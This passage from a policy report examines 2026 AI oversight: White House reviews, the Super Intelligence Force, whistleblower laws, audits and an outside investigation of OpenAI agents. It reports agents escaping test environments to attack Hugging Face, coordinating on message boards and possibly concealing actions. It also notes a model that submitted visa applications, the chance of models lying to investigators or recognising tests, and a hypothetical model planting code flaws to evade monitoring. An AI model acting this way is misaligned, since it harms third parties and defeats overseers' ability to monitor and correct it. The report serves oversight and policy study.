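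Leading companies reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to it, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official said it was final. The administration didn't plan to publish it, so outsiders couldn't learn the thresholds, the models covered or the trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Keeping the tests themselves secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew a test could train a model to do badly on it. It is harder to see why the public can't know which companies take part or how long officials get.

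Events in July had already shown that reviewing one model may reveal little about the company. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The main attack on Hugging Face had begun the day before, and a different, unreleased model carried out most of it. No public account suggests that the review alerted officials to what the agents in that attack were doing.

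In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about the companies' voluntary agreements. They called the agreements progress, but argued that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. They asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, is the White House's task force on AI, named after the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Carter (2026),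 in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority or budget and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It exists at the president's direction, so a later president could abolish it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule. But its members have legal powers in their other jobs, which gives companies a reason to cooperate.

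Its work builds on an accord that Trump published on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside audits, and a board committee to review progress. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump told reporters that it would be very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year.

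These public accounts don't describe the SI Force having access to the models themselves. The force expects companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and Michael is to build a system for this, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", though there was no discussion of new laws or rules at the first official meeting.

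The task force also adopted a charter at that meeting, on 15 October. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this gave the force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

A warning system of this kind could accept reports of events that fall outside California's definitions, as the visa applications almost certainly did. It is less clear whether companies will report candidly, because the SI Force, which would receive the reports, includes Ferguson, who heads the agency investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their test environments. Aviation handles this problem by separating the office that collects reports from the agency that punishes violations.

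### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would go furthest. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin around September 2028.

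An evaluator who worked at a company every day could see far more than a visiting tester, depending on what the final text allowed. The evaluator might watch a model's abilities change during training, read the monitoring alerts and hear what worries the staff. They would still miss some things, such as unlogged behaviour and anything happening at another company. One person also can't watch thousands of agents, so the evaluator would have to rely heavily on the company's monitoring software.

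Banking offers some evidence on what closer supervision achieves. American supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can get extra attention partly because its neighbours are small. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) matched such banks with similar ones elsewhere and found that the banks with more attention had less risky loans and more stable earnings, without growing more slowly or making less money. The study measured supervisors' time, which isn't quite the same as having them permanently on the premises, but it suggests that close supervision can reduce risk at a reasonable cost.

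Nuclear plants are a closer but less encouraging parallel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick held in the pressure. The corrosion had been developing for years while inspectors worked on the site. A commission review found that its staff had known of several symptoms, including clogged filters, but had not recognised what they meant.

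Something similar happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost more than $6 billion even though dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. Senate investigators later found that the traders had breached the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in four months. The bank's regular reports disclosed some of these breaches to its main regulator, which didn't follow up. Permanent access helped very little in either case, because the inspectors had some of the evidence but failed to put it together. Both dangers also built up gradually, so no single day looked much worse than the one before.

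Inspectors can also come to side with the people they inspect. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. He interviewed staff and found that they deferred too much to the banks. One said they had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. It can happen without bribery, because examiners depend on the bank's employees for information, spend every day with them and may hope to work there later.

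AI evaluators would probably feel this pressure more strongly. Few people have the necessary skills, a handful of companies employ many of them, and those companies pay far more than any government. A law could require evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected, although this would make recruitment harder. It could also require them to move between companies regularly, much as the nuclear regulator has limited inspectors to seven years at one plant. Seven years would be far too long in AI, but someone who moved every few months would not have time to learn how a company works.

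Rotation would have another benefit, since an evaluator who had seen a small problem at one company might recognise it at the next. Companies would fear that evaluators would also carry their secrets to the next company. Congress would therefore need strict confidentiality rules to protect those secrets, with a clear exception allowing evaluators to tell their own agency what they had seen.

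## Whistleblowing by AI company employees

Employees of an AI company already know how it works, which a government evaluator placed inside it would need months to learn. Some have worked on several generations of models. They may be the first to see signs of a danger that builds up slowly, but this helps oversight only if they recognise the danger and can report it without serious harm to themselves.

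### What employees see

A safety report describes the tests a company ran on one model. Suppose a team tests one model for six weeks, the next for four and a third for two, each time because the release date is close. Testing time has fallen by two-thirds, although nobody decided to cut it by that much. All three reports could be accurate without mentioning the schedule, so only someone who worked on all three models would know about the decline.

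Employees also know which objections their managers overruled. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to mention this exchange in its framework, release reports or summaries for the state.

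Sometimes only insiders know that a company has skipped its own procedure. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that in 2022 Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. The public learned of this roughly two years later. Kokotajlo believes SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly.

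### Whom California protects

The whistleblower protections that SB 53 added to California's Labor Code have two hidden thresholds, one concerning the employee's job and the other concerning the danger the employee wants to report.

The strongest protections apply only to a "covered employee", which *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law) defines as an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition depends on the employee's duties, so no incident has to have happened. People who test models for dangerous abilities or protect them from theft should qualify. Someone who builds products or runs data centres probably doesn't, and the definition doesn't mention contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. *California's New AI Law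 Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Tech Policy Press) argues that employees should be able to raise less dramatic harms too.

Under Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee may report if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency and reporting rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee can be mistaken, but unease alone is not enough. If the developer has broken no rule, the danger must therefore meet the same single-incident test that limits the companies' own reports.

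The Labor Code defines critical safety incidents slightly more broadly than the reporting law. It counts the theft of model weights even if the theft causes only property damage, whereas the reporting law requires death or bodily injury. It also refers to "foundation models", a term for general-purpose models of any size, where the reporting law refers to frontier models. An employee who handles risks from a frontier developer's smaller models may therefore be covered, even though the developer has no duty to report incidents involving those models. The broader definition makes more people eligible, but it does little for someone worried about a gradual trend.

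A covered employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists, outside researchers or the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own reports and could compare a warning with them. A covered employee who warned the office about a danger that didn't involve breaking the law might have no protection under this section.

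Everyone else depends on section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a violation of law to the government or within the company. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal think tank LawAI, calls it the most important existing protection for employees at frontier AI companies. But it doesn't protect reports of serious risks that break no law. SB 53 made it more useful by creating new rules whose violation employees can report. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees are now protected when they report that a developer has concealed a critical safety incident, made materially false statements about its framework or failed to follow it.

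### An engineer on another team

Suppose an engineer maintains the software that schedules a company's training runs. In January, people review 90% of the AI-written code that goes into it. The share falls by ten percentage points a month, to 30% in July, because AI writes more code than people have time to read. No manager announces a change of policy. The engineer worries that a model could insert a flaw that helps it avoid monitoring, and that nobody would notice.

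The engineer probably isn't a covered employee, because her job is to keep training runs on schedule. She could argue that reviewing AI-written code helps address the risk of losing control of a model. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, consider the protections inadequate as written but think the state could largely compensate through its interpretation of them. Until it does, she would be taking a considerable risk by relying on her argument about code review.

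Under the general law, she needs to point to a violation, so a vague safety framework also weakens employees' legal protection. If her employer's framework promises that people will review all AI-written code in sensitive systems, the company was already breaking its promise in January. If it promises only "a combination of human and automated review", the company complies whether people review 90% of that code or 30%.

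A covered employee would also find this trend hard to report. The fall from 50% to 40% is not obviously more dangerous than the fall from 60% to 50%, so there is no clear month in which the danger became "specific and substantial". The engineer's best option may be to give her figures to a colleague in security, who could report that unreviewed code might let a model evade control. Section 1107.1 doesn't require first-hand knowledge, but it doesn't expressly protect someone who helps a covered colleague make a report.

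### What happens to a concern, and to the person who raised it

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. To use this channel, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The company must update the employee every month on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom the employee accuses.

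The quarterly rule helps directors spot gradual danger, because those who read similar concerns in four consecutive quarters may see a pattern that no manager reported. But the section sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require the company to fix the problem or tell the state. A company could write in twelve monthly updates that it is still investigating. The rule also applies only to concerns raised through the anonymous process, so it wouldn't have brought the two OpenAI employees' emails to the board.

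If a company punishes a covered employee for a protected report, the employee can sue. She must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether refusing would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend such an order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

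A firing at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may decide not to risk raising objections themselves.

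### Illinois, the European Union and Congress

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that Illinois copied most of this design in SB 315, which has the same definition of a covered employee and also requires an anonymous internal process with monthly updates. The Illinois law improves on California's by letting covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency, which will also receive the companies' incident reports. However, only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, so a fired employee can't sue under it.

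The engineer might be better protected under a state's general whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues note that most states protect only reports of legal violations, naming New York as the exception. Illinois has also protected reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety since it amended its general law in January 2025. Neither state requires such a danger to threaten 50 lives.

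The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group, including contractors, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and it must concern a breach of EU law, which includes conduct that defeats the law's purpose. An employee can go to the press if, for example, officials have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason.

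The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reports about the AI Act in November 2025. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel dedicated to AI. The Directive's protections for these reports were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The engineer could argue that the decline in code review breaches her employer's duty to reduce systemic risks. But if she works in San Francisco, European courts could probably do little about her dismissal.

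US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill's protections don't depend on computing power, revenue or the employee's job. It protects current and former employees and contractors who report a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company.

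An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. Remedies would include getting the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation for legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

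The bill would help the engineer considerably, but Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond" from it. With those words included, she would need to reasonably believe both that the danger exists and that her employer has dealt with it badly. The company could answer that it had installed an AI tool to review the code, and a court would have to decide whether that response was appropriate. No other federal whistleblower law uses this phrase, so the courts might take years to settle what it means.

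They also point out that the bill doesn't cover employees of outside evaluators. A researcher at an organisation such as METR who discovered that a developer had reported its test results selectively wouldn't be protected, because the developer isn't the researcher's employer. The bill's protection for reporting violations also leaves out state law, so it wouldn't extend to reports of SB 53 breaches.

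| Law | Who can report | Dangers that break no law | Protection for going to the press | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered employees | Only those resulting from a catastrophic risk | No | In force |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Covered employees | Only those resulting from a catastrophic risk | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, applicants and suppliers' staff | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of EU law | Under certain conditions | In force, with AI Act reports included from August 2026 |
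| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | No | Pending in August 2026 |

The federal bill has made little progress. In June 2026, Legisletter's bill tracker *S. 1792* showed no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee in May 2025. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. The proposal also has lower priority than some other demands. ARI and its partners cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" when they asked the Senate for AI legislation in September, but left whistleblower protection out of their minimum requirements.

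### From exit agreements to the "right to warn"

The push for these laws began with a dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork. When Kokotajlo left in 2024, OpenAI would let him keep his equity only if he promised not to disparage the company. Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* values the equity at about $1.7 million. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

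Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up any whistleblower reward and to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements.

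In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies, most from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. The Hill reports that six of them signed anonymously. The letter revealed little about any particular model. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal, a gap that the federal bill and section 1107.1 try to fill.

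### The accounts of 2026

Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026 (Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*). One was Anthropic's lead safeguards researcher, according to Mission Local, and another Anthropic researcher quit over safety concerns in early September. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left by early October and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

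A resignation shows that someone well informed is worried enough to give up a very good job. But it is a poor way to track a gradual danger, because the person who leaves stops seeing the evidence. Their replacement, who never saw the earlier level of caution, may also take the current one as normal.

The warnings from OpenAI's two employees were much more specific, but the public learned of them only on 29 September, more than two months after the break-in. By then OpenAI was promising to act promptly on reported security problems. If the employees had gone to a regulator in the spring, officials might have started asking about OpenAI's test environments before the agents got out. It isn't clear that the law would have protected the employees. They would have needed to be covered employees who reasonably foresaw a catastrophe, or to have evidence that OpenAI was breaking the law.

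The largest employee action was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July. Its signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at more than 1,200, including senior executives.

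AI company staff signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause. The letter showed how widely staff shared this concern, but it didn't disclose anything that an official could investigate.

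OpenAI's Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development. He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's involvement makes the letter weaker evidence of dissent than the number of signatures suggests. Still, almost a quarter of those who signed on the first day withheld their names, even though their employers could accept the letter.

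The account closest to a report of gradual danger came on 24 November, when Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. Staff also accused managers of putting winning ahead of safety, according to a summary in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. A judgment like this need not rest on a single event, so a law that requires companies to report incidents wouldn't capture it. The American AI laws also don't protect employees who share it with a journalist, so they must rely on staying anonymous.

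### How often insiders uncover wrongdoing

The best evidence on employee whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the whistleblowers whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

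Smaller frauds show a similar pattern. Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 cases in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations*. Employees supplied 52% of those tips, so they exposed about 22% of all the cases. The typical fraud had lasted twelve months before anyone caught it.

These figures cover only discovered frauds, so they don't show how likely an employee is to speak up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. Employees are better at finding wrongdoing than many official watchdogs, but they still miss or keep quiet about much of it.

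They would probably do worse when risk rises slowly. An accountant who finds a false invoice has evidence she can compare with what the company bought. The law forbids the act, and a second accountant would probably agree about what happened. The engineer in the earlier example has only a falling percentage, and her colleagues may disagree about whether it matters. Each reduction has a sensible explanation, and nobody needs to lie. She also has no obvious moment to report it, and the lower level of review seems more normal with every month she waits.

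Rewards might encourage employees to report some kinds of wrongdoing. In the 2010 study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. SB 53 and the federal bill offer no such reward. A reward for warning about gradual danger would be difficult to design, because an early warning that prevents harm may leave no loss to recover and no proof that the danger was real.

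### Leaks and false alarms

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had argued to Senator Wiener's team that broad whistleblower protection would harm them by letting employees reveal proprietary information. He was also concerned that some employees would use the protections unfairly if too many people had them.

Companies have good reason to keep some information secret, since details of a security flaw could help an attacker. But SB 53 protects only reports to officials and within the company, which are much less dangerous than publication. A 2016 federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence when they suspect a violation of law. California could therefore extend its protections to every employee without encouraging anyone to publish a secret. Narrow protection doesn't prevent leaks, because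 employees who can't safely go to an official may go to a reporter instead.

Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect public disclosure, except of classified information, when other channels have failed, would be futile or would be too slow for an imminent danger. This protection would be new in American law and carries more risk, though the EU already has a similar rule. It would do little for the engineer, because a gradual danger is rarely imminent. Before going public, she would have to report the danger and show that nobody had acted within a reasonable time.

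False alarms are a more manageable problem in AI than in finance. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The staff of frontier AI companies are a far smaller group. If 10,000 employees had protection and 1% of them made a report each year, officials would receive 100 reports a year. Some would come from people who misunderstood what they saw or had a grudge against a manager. But officials should hesitate to dismiss the weaker reports, because five vague complaints about code review from different teams might be stronger evidence of a problem than one detailed complaint.

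### Money, visas and a shared outlook

Many employees have a lot to lose by speaking up. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Courts haven't settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. If it doesn't, double back pay for a year out of work would come to 86 to 112% of what the engineer would have earned, so the doubling might only replace the missing equity. Shares from earlier years may be worth several times an annual salary, and they could lose value if a warning damaged the company.

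Employees on work visas face another risk, because losing their job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues recommend letting these employees remain and work while their complaint is pending. They also recommend banning contracts that discourage reporting, since an unenforceable clause can still frighten someone who doesn't know it can't be enforced.

Legal protection for whistleblowers can't help if employees don't think anything is wrong. People often join an AI company because they believe in what it is building, and those who lose that belief tend to leave. The staff who remain may be sincere and well informed but too comfortable with risks that would alarm an outsider.

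The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 illustrates both the value of insiders and this weakness. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable because each flight returned safely. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, wrote to his managers six months before the accident that a seal failure could kill people. The night before the launch, he and several colleagues argued for a delay because of the cold, but their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died the next day.

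## Audits, investigations and penalties

The duties described so far depend on what companies write about themselves and what their employees are willing to reveal. Outsiders can check a company's statements through a regular audit, an investigation after an accident, or a lawsuit. No American law yet in force requires frontier developers to be audited.

### Compliance and risk

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own safety framework require. A company with a dangerous model can pass one, because whether a model is dangerous is a matter for a risk assessment.

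Suppose a framework promises that two experts will spend 40 hours trying to get each new model to break into a well-defended network. The experts do this, the model fails to break in, and the company publishes the result. An auditor checks the timesheets and test logs and finds that the company fully complied. But with better tools and 400 hours, the model would have broken in. The auditor made no mistake, because the auditor was not asked to judge whether 40 hours was enough.

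This gap can widen over time. Forty hours might be enough for this year's model and far too little for one released two years later, but the company would pass the audit both times. Compliance audits are still useful because a good one could find that a company broke its own internal policies, as California's attorney general alleges OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

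### Illinois's yearly audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

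The developer still chooses its auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has long had this problem. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed.

*SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists what the Illinois audit report must contain. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report must also describe the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary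 for the work.

Nothing on that list covers whether the developer's models are dangerous. Crowell & Moring describes the audits as examining "model risks and mitigations", and an auditor would have to read the company's risk assessments to check that it had done them. But the auditor wouldn't have to repeat the tests or decide whether they were good enough. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the law a move from self-reporting to independent verification, but the law provides for much more independent verification of compliance than of risk.

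The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reads the law as also requiring the developer to publish a redacted version of the report and send it to officials, but another firm, Crowell & Moring, says officials get a copy only on request. The California committee's description is closer to Crowell & Moring's reading. If that reading is correct, the public will see only a summary written by the developer.

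### California's registries and the White House deadline

California passed two laws in 2026 that cover compliance audits and risk assessments separately. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) explains that AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess systems for safety and risk. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028.

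The version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee analysed in July had two kinds of standard. A minimum compliance standard would test whether a system met the law's requirements. An advanced safety standard would cover systems that went well beyond those requirements, and a verification organisation would judge whether a system's level of risk was appropriate, given its uses and the likelihood and severity of harm. That version created no liability for failing a standard, and a supporter described the framework as voluntary.

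California is therefore preparing to certify examiners without requiring frontier developers to be examined. In November 2026, a report that Newsom had commissioned recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress would also go further than Illinois. Licensed organisations would check compliance twice a year and assess whether the developer's framework was adequate, which would address the problem of the 40-hour test.

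The White House has the earliest deadline. On 3 December, the six companies in its AI accord agreed with the SI Force, the president's AI task force, to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

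The deadlines are also in an odd order. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It doesn't need minimum internal standards for those controls until 31 January 2027, when it also aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start a month before they have a standard to audit against. If the companies let them, they could use that month to criticise the draft standards.

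### Whether enough auditors exist

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional standards, certification and a duty of confidentiality first. The shortage they described is real, at least for risk assessments, though trade associations have an interest in delaying audits.

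Compliance audits need fewer rare skills than testing the models does. If a team of ten spent three months at each of six companies, the work would occupy about 15 people full time for a year. Accounting and computer security firms already employ many people who can check a company's records against its promises. It is much harder to find people who can bring out a model's hidden abilities or tell whether it is behaving well only because it recognises a test, and many of them work for the developers.

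Demand could also grow quickly. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, although one company may have several of them. Anthropic has proposed public or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they don't depend on any one developer for their income. This is a good idea, but even with more funding, new evaluators can't become experienced within a year.

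### What METR and Redwood could investigate

The METR and Redwood Research investigation of OpenAI's agents is the best available example of how terms of access affect findings, and Greenblatt sets out those terms in detail. On 29 July 2026, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set an 18-day period for the investigation to cover, from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later, which may be why Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained to OpenAI that the auditors had received data on only one week.

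| Left out by agreement | What the investigation couldn't establish |
|---|---|
| Similar incidents, including message boards that agents had used since May | Whether the attack was part of a growing pattern |
| The agents' willingness to do worse in other circumstances | How much harm they might have caused |
| How training produced the behaviour | Whether OpenAI's next models would behave the same way |
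| OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach | Whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions |
| OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs | Whether the company had fixed the problem |

The 18 days included the 27 June alert, after which OpenAI staff let the evaluation continue. But the investigators couldn't judge that decision, because none of their seven questions concerned the company's conduct. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". Someone who knew only that outsiders had investigated might wrongly assume that they had found no such failures.

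The access investigators had within those limits also affected the results. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the three investigators back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators substantially revised the report after the extra visits. They estimated that they ended up with a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week, so their account of what the agents did is probably sound.

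The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

Because of the volume of data, Greenblatt and his colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using "flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time", according to The Next Web.

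An earlier review also had narrow terms. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models, noted that OpenAI hadn't asked it to determine whether a better-funded group could make the models more dangerous. Both that review and the 2026 investigation were voluntary, so OpenAI could have refused access. Greenblatt and his colleagues called their investigation an excellent precedent, which is fair when the alternative was no outside investigation.

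Investigators could have stronger rights. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anthropic's proposal for regular evaluations would require evaluators to protect confidential information but otherwise let them publish criticism of the company, including of how it treated them.

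A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggested access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The commenter wanted this access to be compulsory once an incident passed "some predetermined severity". That threshold is a fixed trigger, and it could exclude the small early incidents that reveal a pattern.

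### False statements and fines

The reporting laws in California and Illinois also prohibit companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

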